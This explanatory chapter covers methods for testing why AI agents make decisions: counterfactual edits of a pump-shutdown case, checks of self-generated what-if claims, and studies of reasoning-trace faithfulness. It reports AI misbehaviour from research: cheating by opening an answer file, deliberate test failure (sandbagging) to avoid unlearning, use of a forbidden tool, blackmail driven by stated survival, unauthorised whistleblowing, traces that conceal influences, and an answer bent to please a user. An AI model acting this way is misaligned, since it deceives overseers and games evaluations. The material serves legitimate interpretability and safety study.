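Once the tester knows that the risk mattered, she looks for the smallest change in it that flips the agent's usual choice. The agent mostly shuts down the pump at a 1% risk and mostly keeps it running at 0.1%, so she tries values in between. It shuts down the pump in 56% of runs at 0.7% and in 44% at 0.3%, and the two choices are equally likely at 0.5%. She can now tell the manager that when a shutdown costs $20,000, this agent would usually have kept the pump running if the risk had been below 0.5%.

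A rough threshold is usually enough, and finding a precise one takes many runs when an agent is this inconsistent. Its shutdown rate is only three percentage points lower at 0.4% than at 0.5%, and detecting a difference that small takes about 2,100 runs of each version.

Halving the risk flips the decision, but so does raising the cost above $40,000. Which change is smaller depends on how the tester compares dollars with percentages. As a share of the ranges in the earlier grid, both are about 13%. She might as well report both, since the manager may be able to replace a seal but not change the price of lost production.

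### When an edit misleads

Changing one fact at a time doesn't show what decided a case when either of two facts was enough to produce the decision. Philosophers call such a decision overdetermined. Suppose another work order lists a 4% injury risk and an insurer's rule against running pumps with worn seals. The agent shuts the pump down in 98% of runs. It still does so in 97% when only the risk is lowered, to 0.1%, and in 96% when only the insurer's rule is deleted. A tester who stopped there would wrongly conclude that neither fact mattered, but making both changes lowers the rate to 5%.

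Testing every combination of factors shows what decided the case, but five factors have 32 combinations, which means 3,200 runs at 100 each. A check that takes fewer runs starts from the version with all the worrying facts removed and adds them back one at a time. In this case, adding back either the risk or the rule alone would raise the rate from 5% to more than 95%.

Edits can also change more than the tester intended. If she replaces "worn seal" with "new seal" in the original order to lower the injury risk, the shutdown rate might fall from 65% to 20%. But a new seal also means there is nothing to repair. If she leaves the worn seal and fences off the pump so nobody can be hurt, the rate might fall only to 35%. In that case, 15 of the 45 percentage points in the first drop had nothing to do with people's safety.

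In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues (2026) investigated why language models misbehave. One model, Kimi K2 Thinking, had to find a secret number from unreliable hints, and it often cheated by opening the file that held the answer. To test whether the seriousness of the assessment mattered, they presented the task as a casual guessing game, and cheating fell from 76.8% to 56.5%. But with this change, the model also treated the task more often in its reasoning as a puzzle with a hidden trick, which is itself a reason to look for the file. The seriousness of the assessment may therefore have mattered more than the 20-point drop suggests.

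Sometimes the model doesn't act on the edit. DeepSeek R1, another model in the investigation, deliberately failed an arithmetic test in 60.5% of runs after reading that a score above 50% would lead to "unlearning" instead of deployment. This looked like self-preservation. The reasoning traces suggested the model was confused about whether the user wanted a low score, so Singh and colleagues added a sentence asking for its best work. It still failed on purpose in 34.9% of runs, often after acknowledging the sentence and giving reasons to disregard it. More thorough changes to the instructions reduced the rate to 4.2%. A tester who had tried only that sentence might have concluded that more than half of the behaviour was self-preservation. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes similar cases, including one in which Gemini 3 Pro used a forbidden tool until the instructions covered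 what to do when the permitted one broke.

An edited case may also look artificial. Suppose the agent shuts the pump down 90% of the time when it suspects a test and 40% of the time otherwise. If the original order makes it suspect a test in 10% of runs, the overall shutdown rate is 45%. A clumsy edit that lowers the risk to exactly zero might make it suspect a test in 60% of runs, which would raise the overall rate to 70% and make the agent seem more careful when there is no risk.

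It helps to compare only the runs in which the agent doesn't mention a test in its trace, although an agent can suspect one without writing it down. The tester can't assume that suspicion makes an agent behave better, either. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* also reports work by Lindner and colleagues on Gemini models that recognised a test for a particular kind of misbehaviour and then chose to misbehave.

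### The funding email

The most detailed of these investigations concerns an agent that had to weigh its task against a serious harm. Singh and colleagues asked Kimi K2.5, a newer model from the same developer, to make a company's email to investors as compelling as possible. The company's files included a legal review showing that its main client, a government agency in Myanmar, was using the product for mass surveillance of ethnic minorities. The agent could improve the email as asked, refuse, or add a warning to the investors, which the researchers counted as whistleblowing. A second language model, Gemini 3 Pro, sorted the runs.

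The researchers first replaced the surveillance material with routine content, and whistleblowing fell from 65% to zero, so the material was the trigger. They then changed individual facts to see which aspects of the material mattered.

| Change to the case | Runs with a warning |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| The product tracks vehicles instead of people | 35% |
| No mention that the agent works unsupervised | 51% |
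| The review states that investors face no risk | 54% |
| The review states that the operations are lawful | 56% |
| The company is in Sweden instead of Myanmar | 59% |
| Several changes combined | about 3% |

Removing the ethical problem had the largest effect of any single change. Singh and colleagues describe this effect as roughly three times the size of any other, but it was about twice the 14-point drop from removing the mention of unsupervised work. The smaller effects are uncertain. The researchers mention 70 runs in which the agent warned investors, and if those are the 65%, there were about 108 runs in all. With that many runs per version, a 10-point drop could be chance.

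The company's country is a real example of a cause hidden by stronger ones. Moving the company to Sweden made little difference on its own. After the researchers removed several other reasons for whistleblowing, including a cue that the email misrepresented the business, the same move cut the rate from 19% to 3%.

The agent's stated motives did not always match the results of changing the case, where ethics had by far the largest effect. In one version, the agent had to justify each change to the email. Among the runs with a warning, it cited protecting investors in 100%, legal compliance in 97% and ethical concerns in 84%. When the researchers instead asked it to rank its motives afterward, it most often put human rights first, in line with the experiments, so the reasons it gave evidently depended on how they asked.

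They also used the justifications to check the ethical edit. Once the product tracked vehicles, the agent stopped citing human rights, but it still cited some ethical concern in 26% of runs. The edit hadn't removed everything the agent objected to, so the effect of ethics may be larger than the 30-point drop.

Changing the recipient had an even larger effect than changing the ethics. With everything else the same, the agent disclosed the surveillance in 88% of emails to the board and 56% of those to a company considering a takeover, but in 29% to a reporter, 23% to a regulator and 11% to landlords. Singh and colleagues infer that the agent disclosed the surveillance mainly to protect people who were about to make a financial decision. The low rate for the regulator supports this inference, because someone who wanted the surveillance stopped would have good reason to tell a regulator. But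 changing the recipient also changes the consequences of disclosure. Telling the board keeps the matter inside the company, while telling a landlord leaks a confidential review to someone who can do little about the surveillance. A person with purely ethical motives might also be more willing to tell the board than a landlord.

Two further edits changed how much disclosure would hurt the company. The agent still warned investors in 64% of runs when it read that disclosure would do the company significant damage, and in 57% when it read that disclosure would probably put the company out of business. The researchers took this to mean that the agent wasn't trying to protect the company. A very large increase in harm to the company also hardly changed the decision, so in this case the agent had no clear rate at which it traded risk against that harm.

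These weights are specific to this case. In a variant where the surveillance helped clear people off land for government building projects, a bare statement that everything was lawful cut whistleblowing from 62% to 33%, while citing actual statutes cut it only to 46%. In a third scenario, about marketing nicotine to young adults, neither kind of legal statement lowered the rate by more than 9 points. Singh and colleagues couldn't fully explain the differences. The results also depend on the model, as DeepSeek V3.2 never blew the whistle in the original case.

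### Letting a language model question a simulator

When a policy controls a robot, the case consists of the positions and actions of things in a simulator, and the tester has to decide which of them to change. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Enhancing RL Safety with Counterfactual LLM Reasoning*, used a language model for part of that task. They used a model checker, which calculates the exact probability of an event under a given policy, to find the states one step before a trained cleaning robot failed. GPT-4 Turbo then explained each mistake and proposed a different action.

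Forcing the robot to take those actions cut its probability of running out of energy from 0.603 to 0.406. Forcing it to take its second choice instead, the alternative COViz shows to viewers, raised the probability to 0.660. This shows that the proposed actions were better, but not why the policy preferred the worse ones. About three-quarters of the explanations the researchers reviewed seemed sensible to them, but these were explanations of the failure, written by a model that had not examined why the policy chose its actions.

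Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, went further with a system called AXIS, in which the language model runs the experiments itself. A user asks, for example, why vehicle 0 moved into the left lane. The model receives a text description of what happened and then works in rounds. In each round it writes one query:

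- "remove" reruns the scene without a given vehicle.
- "whatif" makes a vehicle carry out a different manoeuvre from a given time.
- "add" puts in a new vehicle with its own destination.
- "what" looks up what a vehicle was doing at some moment.

The simulator runs the query and returns the new movements and the reward the vehicle in question would have earned. The model drafts an explanation from the result and chooses its next query. It stops when it decides it has enough information or after ten rounds, then combines everything into a final answer. The process took about five rounds on average.

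In the example about vehicle 0, the model first removed vehicle 1, and vehicle 0 stayed in its lane. The model then put vehicle 1 back and made vehicle 0 stay in its lane, which lowered the scores for both safety and efficiency. It concluded that vehicle 0 had changed lanes because vehicle 1 cut in and blocked the way. This is the same procedure as in the pump case, except that the model chose the edits. The lane change scored better on both safety and efficiency, so the explanation doesn't show how the car would trade one for the other.

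Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS with five language models on ten driving scenarios with up to five vehicles. Five scenarios involved normal driving, two had a vehicle behaving irrationally, and three had vehicles hidden from view. Claude 3.5, acting as judge, scored each explanation from 1 to 5 by comparing it with one the researchers wrote. It also tried to predict the car's goal and next action from the explanation. The table compares each model working alone with the same model using AXIS.

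| Model | Correctness (1–5) | Goal predicted | Next action predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

Correctness rose for every model, but the comparison favours AXIS. For each question, the researchers used the draft from any round with the highest combined score for correctness and the judge's preference, whereas the model alone had one attempt. The best of several drafts will usually beat a single draft even if the simulator contributed nothing. The judge's predictions are a fairer test because they weren't used to choose the drafts. Predictions of the goal improved with four models, but predictions of the next action improved with only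 two. The percentages fit 22 questions per model, so a gain of 14 points is three questions. With no explanation at all, the judge still predicted 56% of goals and 53% of next actions correctly.

The individual explanations are better evidence that the queries help. Without the simulator, GPT-4.1 attributed the lane change to vehicle 1 having moved ahead and "creating space", which is nearly the reverse of what happened. With it, all the models identified the obstruction. The models did worse in the other scenarios. They never tested what would happen if a driver behaved irrationally, and when vehicles were hidden, they either missed the hidden cause or assumed that every other car was hidden. A system like this can only find causes that the language model varies. A model querying a simulated plant might never remove the note about last month's accident. No people took part in the evaluation,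 so we don't yet know whether AXIS helps a human reader.

### Testing the agent's own what-if claims

It would be quicker to ask the agent what would have changed its decision. It might answer, "I would have continued if the risk were under 0.1%." Researchers call this a self-generated counterfactual explanation. Unlike most stated reasons, it can be checked directly, by running the case again with the risk set to 0.09%. The tester has to do this in a fresh session, because an agent that can still see its claim may act to match it.

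The pump agent's claim is valid, because the agent usually keeps the pump running at 0.09%. But the claim is misleading, because the real threshold is 0.5%. A manager who relied on it would expect a shutdown at 0.3%, where the agent usually keeps the pump running. If the agent had said "under 0.9%", it would have named a much smaller change, but the claim would have been false, because at 0.89% the agent still shuts the pump down more often than not. A good answer has to be valid and name the smallest change that would alter the decision.

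Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) introduced the basic check in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* They asked a model to reverse a paragraph's sentiment with as few changes as possible, then checked whether the model classified the new version differently. Free text has too many possible edits for anyone to know which was the smallest.

In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) got around this by using small tables of data. Seven language models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a house cost more than $1.5 million and whether a patient had heart disease. Each case had two to four features, and each dataset covered every combination of their values, for a total of between 1,600 and 1,936 cases. The researchers recorded each model's prediction for every case, so they knew exactly where its answers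 changed.

To compare changes in different features, they used Gower's distance, which divides each change by that feature's range and averages over the features. The excess distance of a valid claim is

d(original, claimed case) − d(original, nearest case that flips).

With two features and the ranges from the pump grid, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.1% is a distance of 0.115, and lowering it from 1% to 0.5% is a distance of 0.064. The claimed change is therefore too large by about 0.05, or 5% of the greatest possible distance.

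| | Asked for a change that flips the prediction | Asked for the smallest such change |
|---|---|---|
| Valid claims, income data, average of seven models | 97% | 36% |
| Claims naming exactly the smallest change, all data | 3% | 15% |
| Average overshoot of valid claims by OpenAI's o3 (income, houses, heart disease) | 16%, 42%, 50% | 2%, 1%, 2% |

When asked only for a change that would alter their answer, the models proposed very large ones. To turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, o3 gave the largest house in the dataset in 46% of cases, with every feature at its maximum. A claim like that is very likely to be true, but it says almost nothing about what decided the original case. When asked for the smallest change that would work, the models proposed changes that were too small, and most of their claims were false. No model named the exact smallest change more than 32%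 of the time on any dataset.

Mayne and colleagues tested whether their set-up explained the models' failures and found that it mostly didn't. Llama 3.3 70B's predictions changed little across 50 rewordings of the income question, and 91.4% of its false claims stayed false under all of them. The reasoning models could compare distances almost perfectly. The problem seemed to be that the models didn't try to predict their own answers. None of 30 reasoning traces from a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 considered how the model itself would respond to the changed case, and the traces often described the prediction as though some other system had made it. Instructing the model to predict its own answers raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%. The researchers suspect that models would need training aimed at self-prediction.

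A later study, *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026), seems more favourable. It had ten Llama and Qwen models edit film reviews and pairs of sentences to flip their own classifications. Each doubling in model size came with a 12-point rise in the share of edits that worked, whereas Mayne and colleagues saw no clear benefit from a more capable model. The two results are compatible, because Kalyvas's smallest model had 1 billion parameters and Mayne's had 27 billion, so much of the improvement may come from models becoming able to do the task at all. Flipping a film review is also easier than finding a threshold, since swapping "terrible" for "great" goes well past it. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how close the edits stayed to the original text, but they couldn't tell whether a smaller edit would have worked.

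When a model was prompted to identify the key reasons for its classification and then edit those, its edits became smaller and matched human judgements of the important words more closely. These explanations looked better but were less faithful, because the edits flipped the classification less reliably.

An explanation can still be informative without identifying the threshold. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) gave a second model the explanation for one answer and had it predict the first model's answer to a related case. Explanations improved these predictions for every model it evaluated. An agent that says it weighed the injury risk may well respond to that risk, even if it is wrong about the point at which it would change its decision.

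All of these models made simple classifications, and most are now old, so the error rates may not apply to a current agent with tools. A claim about the pump is still easy to test. The tester runs the work order with a value just below the figure the agent named, to see whether the choice flips, and then with one partway back towards the original 1%. If the agent keeps the pump running at 0.3%, the 0.1% it claimed was too low, and she can continue the search from there.

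## Testing the agent's stated reasons

A tester can check a what-if claim by running the changed case, but agents mostly give other kinds of explanation. The pump agent might say how heavily it weighs injuries against money, or write a paragraph of reasoning before it acts. Both are claims about what caused the decision, and the tester can compare them with her measurements of the agent's behaviour.

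### Asking for the weights

A model that claims to care about floor space when it picks a flat may only be repeating what most people would say. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, got around this by giving GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini preferences that nobody could guess. They invented 100 choosers, each with its own kind of decision, so that Macbeth always chose between condos and Thor between refrigerators. The two options always differed in five attributes. Each attribute had a random weight between −100 and +100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. A chooser picked the option with the higher total

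Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ,

where wᵢ is the weight of attribute i and xᵢ is its value, rescaled to a common range. The researchers trained both models on 50 choices by each chooser, 5,000 in all, and never showed them the weights.

The researchers then had the models make 50 new choices for each chooser and estimated the weights behind those choices with logistic regression. These measured weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the training had worked. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models ten times per chooser how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The models made no choices in these conversations, so they couldn't infer the weights from their own answers.

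| Correlation of reported with measured weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, which never saw the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Model trained on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Same model after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Preferences nobody trained in, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Preferences nobody trained in, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

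The first row shows that common sense alone would help a model very little. For the third row, the researchers showed the models the correct weights for half of the choosers, tested them on the other half, and then swapped the halves. The last two rows come from 100 new choosers with new kinds of decisions. With no examples, the models relied on their own ideas of, say, which cereal Jean Valjean would like.

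That last result matters most for a real agent, whose preferences nobody wrote down, but it is also the hardest to interpret. Common sense could shape both the choice of cereal and the report about it, so the two could agree without any self-knowledge. The random weights ruled this out in the first three rows. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect. Training on the choices may simply have disposed the models to give matching reports. For comparison, the highest correlation anyone has found between people's reported and measured weights is about 0.80, according to Plunkett and colleagues.

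For the pump, a correlation of 0.74 makes the reports useful but imprecise. They account for 55% of the variation in the measured weights (0.74²), compared with 29% at a correlation of 0.54. If both sets of weights are spread evenly between −100 and +100, a reported weight of 80 suggests a measured weight of about 59, give or take 39, at a correlation of 0.74.

An error in either weight makes the exchange rate wrong too. Under the rule fitted to the agent's decisions, raising the risk from 0.1% to 4%, the ends of the earlier grid, changes the log-odds of a shutdown by 1.2 × 3.9, or 4.7. Raising the cost from $5,000 to $160,000 changes them by 0.3 × 15.5, also 4.7, so the two weights are equal in size. An agent that reported 80 for risk and 40 for cost would be right that both matter, but its report would imply an exchange rate of $8 million per injury, twice the $4 million implied by its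 choices.

An engineer could still use such reports to decide which of a dozen factors to put in the grid. When she asks the agent, she should state the range of each factor, because "how heavily do you weigh the risk?" has no definite answer without that range.

### What reasoning traces leave out

An agent reports how it weighs risk against cost only when asked, but it writes a reasoning trace before every action. The trace can omit things that influenced the decision, even though it looks like a record of it. Turpin and colleagues gave the best-known evidence of this in 2023. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts how they gave models prompts with added text that suggested a particular answer. The models' answers shifted towards it, but their reasoning never mentioned the suggestion. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines the same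 problem in models trained to reason at length before answering. Some reasoning models have even denied seeing a hint that they were demonstrably using.

How often a model omits a cue from its stated reasons varies widely with the cue. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, tested seven kinds of cue and checked whether models mentioned them in the answers they had switched because of the cue. DeepSeek R1 mentioned one cue in 59% of those answers, five others in 6 to 34%, and the last one never. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, mentioned no cue in more than 7%. A mention also didn't prove that the cue had influenced the answer. When R1 mentioned one of the six cues, that cue had switched its answer in 11% to 85% of cases, depending on the cue. Both models are now old, and cues such as a suggested answer are an artificial influence.

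In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) changed facts in the question itself. In their opening example, they asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials and explained the choice by the candidates' ages, skills and traits. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. None of its explanations in either version mentioned gender.

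Their method turns this comparison into a score. A second language model lists the facts in a question and rewrites the question with one fact changed or removed. The fact's measured influence is how far the model's answers shift, calculated using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Its stated influence is how often the fact appears as a reason in the model's explanations. The faithfulness score is the correlation between measured and stated influence.

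The pump agent's work order could include figures like these. The first three measured influences come from the shutdown rates in the earlier test, and the rest of the table is invented.

| Fact | Shutdown rate after changing it (originally 65%) | Measured influence | Explanations that name it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury risk | 38% | 0.151 | 95% |
| Shutdown cost | 35% | 0.186 | 60% |
| Pump manufacturer | 61% | 0.003 | 0% |
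| Note about last month's accident | 40% | 0.129 | 5% |

The correlation is 0.67, which seems high for an agent whose explanations almost never mention the accident, even though it affects the agent's decisions. If the agent named the accident in 95% of its explanations, the correlation would rise only to 0.79. Four facts are too few for a reliable correlation, so Matton and colleagues pool information across similar questions. They also argue that knowing which facts a model leaves out is at least as important as the correlation. In the pump example, a manager who knew that the accident note influenced the agent could delete such notes from work orders or discount the agent's caution after an accident.

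They applied the method to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On questions designed to reveal social bias, the models' explanations hid the influence of bias, as earlier work had found, and of safety measures. On medical questions, the explanations were misleading about which evidence had affected the answer. Hiding a safety rule may be harmless, but an engineer who didn't know about the rule would look in the wrong place for the cause of a cautious decision.

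### How an unmentioned fact gets into a trace

If the accident note affects the decision but the trace doesn't mention it, the note must influence the decision in some other way. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) traced how this happens with hints. They gave multiple-choice questions to a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and added a line such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They found 40 questions on which the hint made the model choose the wrong answer more often, by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked one trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the professor.

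They then removed the hint from the prompt, pasted in the first sentence of the trace and let the model finish 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, then three, and so on. The model gave the professor's answer more often as the pasted part got longer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had biased many small decisions, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider, and no single sentence revealed it. The model wrote "Wait" 30% less often when the hint was present.

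An engineer who checks the pump agent's trace for false sentences could therefore find none. The accident note might make the agent mention the worker's exposure twice and the lost production once, and every sentence could still be accurate. She would see the note's effect on the agent's emphasis only by comparing many traces written with the note against many written without it.

### Editing the trace

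An omission shows that a trace is incomplete. It doesn't show whether the reasons that do appear had any effect. To find out, a tester can alter a reason and see whether the action follows:

1. Record a run in which the agent writes "The injury risk is high" and then shuts the pump down.
2. Cut the trace off after that sentence and have the agent finish it many times. This gives the shutdown rate with the original sentence in place.
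3. Replace the sentence with "The injury risk is low", keep everything before it, and again have the agent finish many times.
4. Compare the two rates. If they match, the agent's action didn't depend on what that sentence said.

The third step must discard the rest of the old trace. Otherwise a later line such as "so the expected harm is $40,000" would restore the original reasoning.

In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) applied this to an agent built on GPT-4o. He reversed the logic of the first reasoning step, let the agent continue, and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rate the new answer's similarity to the original from 0 to 1. He counted a nearly identical answer after a strong edit as a violation. The violation rate was 92% for general knowledge, 96% for science and 20% for mathematics. In one case, he forced the agent to start from the premise that humans don't cause global warming, and its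 final answer still scored 0.97.

The contrast between mathematics and the other fields is believable, because a model can recall a fact without reasoning but usually has to work out a sum. The exact rates are less reliable. The paper gives the sample as 500 questions in one place and 30 traces in another, and rates of 92% and 96% can't both come from 30 traces. The questions also didn't involve choosing between actions, and it is sensible for a model to ignore a planted falsehood when the right answer is common knowledge.

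In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) ran a much larger test, with 7,186 problems in seven fields and twelve models whose weights are public. For each problem, OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible but flawed argument for a particular wrong answer. The researchers put this argument at the start of the model's reasoning and let the model continue from there. They scored only the cases where the planted argument opposed the model's original position.

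To pass, a model's reasoning, explanation and answer had to agree with each other, both with and without the planted argument, unless the model openly pointed out what was wrong with an earlier part. The planted argument also had to change the position that either its reasoning or its answer supported. By these standards, 49.7% of results were unfaithful.

| | Faithful |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (highest of the twelve) | 73% |
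| gpt-oss-20b | 32% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 28% |
| Magistral-Small (lowest) | 26% |
| Legal decisions, all models | 70% |
| Mathematics, all models | 28% |
| Writing code, all models | 24% |

Mathematics scores badly here and well in Khanzadeh's test because the two tests count different things. Khanzadeh checked only whether the answer changed. Most of the failures Han and colleagues found were inconsistencies, such as a model reasoning its way to one answer and then giving another. They suggest that a model must correct a wrong step in a calculation before it can finish, and that it often does so without saying so. A legal argument, by contrast, leaves several defensible routes open.

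Under the second condition, as Han and colleagues define it, a model that openly rejects the planted argument and returns to its first answer also fails, because nothing has changed. The 49.7% therefore includes some behaviour that most people would want from an agent, though probably not much, since failures of this condition were the less common kind.

Trace editing also requires control over the model's output, and companies that rent out models often block changes to the reasoning trace. Han and colleagues tried to get around this by putting the planted argument into the conversation, but the models often treated it as something the user had said.

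### An idle sentence or a silent correction

Suppose the tester changes "high" to "low" and the pump agent still chooses a shutdown just as often. The sentence may have had no effect because the agent had effectively settled on a shutdown before writing it, and the risk may have played no part in the decision. But the agent may instead have made a silent correction, going back to the 1% figure in the work order and relying on that without remarking that "low" didn't fit. The risk may then have settled the decision, even though the trace could be word for word the same as in the first case.

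We can separate these explanations by changing the work order as well. If lowering the risk in the work order makes shutdowns less frequent, as it did in the earlier test, then the agent does respond to the risk, but not through the sentence. If the shutdown rate stays the same, either the risk wasn't deciding this case or another fact, such as an insurer's rule, was enough by itself.

Khanzadeh noticed that his agent often spotted the contradiction and returned to its usual answer, but he still concluded that the reasoning was a "narrative veneer". His results can't establish that, because they show that the agent could reach the answer without the original sentence, but not whether the sentence helped when it was there.

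If an agent corrects its reasoning without saying so, its explanation is still defective. An engineer who reads "The injury risk is low" and then sees a shutdown order will either distrust a sound decision or make up a reason for it.

### Letting the agent write the alternative

An edit can also fail to change anything because the new sentence is one the agent would never have written, so it reads like an intrusion. Macar and colleagues tested this in scenarios where models threaten to expose private information. They inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or other grounds for stopping. They wrote some of these by hand and took some from other traces. To get the rest, they had the model write the next sentence repeatedly from the same point and kept the versions that expressed the intended meaning.

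Handwritten and borrowed sentences had little effect on whether the model went through with the threat. Alternative sentences written by the model itself had much larger effects and in some cases stopped the behaviour altogether. In the blackmail runs, the text around the insertion showed no response to 24.5% of handwritten sentences and 11.4% of the model's own. Khanzadeh's tests and those of Han and colleagues both inserted text from outside the model, so they may understate how much a model's own sentences matter.

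For the pump, the tester would keep the trace up to the sentence about risk, then have the agent write that sentence and continue from there 100 times. Some versions will call the risk high and others will call it small. If 80% of the runs that call it high end in a shutdown, compared with 45% of those that call it small, the sentence affects the decision. Everything before the sentence was identical, so only the randomness in the agent's output determined which version it wrote. The method fails if the agent never calls the risk small. It also takes a lot of computation, since testing every sentence in a 40-sentence trace requires 4,000 continuations.

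A removed idea can also reappear later in the trace. Macar and colleagues therefore counted how many times they had to remove a sentence's content before it stopped reappearing, and called this count the sentence's resilience. They then measured a sentence's effect using only the runs in which its content never reappeared.

They applied this method to a well-known blackmail scenario, using 20 traces that had ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models. The models often wrote sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which readers had taken as the motive. These sentences were the easiest kind to remove. After about one to four attempts they did not reappear, and removing them barely changed what the model did. Sentences that laid out a plan had more effect.

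This is good evidence that the sentences weren't the cause. Macar and colleagues also read it as evidence against self-preservation as the cause, but the threat to the model was still in the prompt, and their own work on hints shows that something in the prompt can influence a model that never mentions it. To test the motive itself, a tester would have to remove the threat from the scenario. Selecting runs in which an idea never returns may also bias the results, because those runs may differ from the rest in other ways.

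### Training for truer explanations

Researchers have tried two main ways of making traces more faithful. One trains the model to depend on what it writes. Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, replace one reasoning step with an irrelevant fact, let the model continue, and score the step by

s = log p(a | original trace) − log p(a | altered trace),

where a is the original answer. A score of 0 means that the change made no difference, and a score of 1 means that it made the answer about 2.7 times less likely. They then train the model on the continuations that followed successful disruptions.

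Scores rose for all three small models they trained. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, Mistral-7B went from 0.07 to 0.72. Results also improved on two measures that the method doesn't train for, one in which the researchers changed a step and kept the later steps fixed, and one in which they cut the trace short. Swaroop and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy, but their results show Mistral-7B falling from 50% to 41% on school maths problems, with error ranges that don't overlap. When they left out the part of the training that rewards correct answers, its accuracy fell to 24%.

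The accuracy loss may be a direct result of making the model depend more on each sentence, since a wrong sentence can then mislead it more easily. If a pump agent misread 1% as 0.1% early in its trace, this kind of training could make it less likely to recover. The training also wouldn't make the agent mention the accident note. Swaroop and colleagues warn that a model could come to look more faithful than it is.

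Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, address these omissions directly. They add a cue to a question, such as the user's opinion, and give the model's trace to a second model, which predicts what the first would have answered without the cue. Traces that lead to a correct prediction earn a reward. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites the trace to include the cue's influence, and the rewritten version becomes a training example.

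On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the training raised the second model's detection rate for cue-driven answers from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The trained model still followed the cue. Asked whether it was wrong for a woman to eat her husband's last donut, it reasoned that it was, wrote that it would "adjust my response to align with your perspective", and answered no. The training makes such decisions easier to understand, but improving them still requires fixing the behaviour.

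The gains carried over to some new situations:

| Tested on | Result |
|---|---|
| Cues that the model hadn't seen in training | Large gains |
| Other sets of questions (science, ethics, medicine) | Large gains |
| Cues that argue against an answer | Almost no gain |
| Ordinary changes to the question, with separate training for them | About 2 percentage points at best |

Hase and Potts trained separately for planted cues and for ordinary changes to a question, and they saw no transfer between the two. The last row matters most for the pump, because a different repair cost or injury risk is an ordinary change, and the method helped least with those. The third row suggests that an agent might learn to admit that a manager's note led it to choose a shutdown but still conceal that a note led it to decide against one.

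In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) remove part of a prompt, record how a model's answer changes, and train a model to predict that result when asked. This method doesn't use the trace. They report that a model trained to explain itself usually does so better than a different model trained to explain it, even a more capable one. If this holds for agents, a developer could ask the pump agent what would happen without the accident note, and check a sample of its answers.

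Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that a developer can train a model's description to match its behaviour, or its behaviour to match the description. Suppose the pump agent claims to value an injury at $4 million but acts as though it were $1 million. Changing the description would make the agent honest, but it would still undervalue injuries. To make the original claim true, the developer would have to train the agent to act on the $4 million figure.

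Rewarding a model for correct answers alone may make its reasoning traces less faithful. Han and colleagues compared versions of the same small models at different stages of training. MiMo-7B's faithfulness was 60% after it learned from worked examples and 46% after it then went through reinforcement learning. For Olmo-3-7B, it fell from 61% to 51%. This pattern may not be general, because the comparison covers only two model families and MiMo-7B kept almost all its faithfulness when it went through reinforcement learning without the worked examples.

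Plunkett and colleagues note a widespread view that any training of traces in the most capable models is unsafe, because it could teach the models to deceive. Hase and Potts reward disclosure, which is less risky than rewarding traces for looking good, but the reward still depends on what a second model infers from the trace.

### What a trace is still good for

Barez, Wu and colleagues took the sceptical side in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, first released in 2025. A reply, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), claims in its subtitle that a trace can be faithful without mentioning a hint. The disagreement is partly about whether a trace must list everything that influenced the answer or only contain steps that led to it. The hint experiments show that traces often fail the first standard, but a trace can meet the second while leaving the hint out.

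The work on nudged reasoning supports the narrower claim. The pasted sentences led the model to the professor's answer even when the prompt no longer mentioned the professor, so the sentences themselves affected the answer. An engineer could learn from reading them which arguments led to the answer, but not why the model chose those arguments over others.

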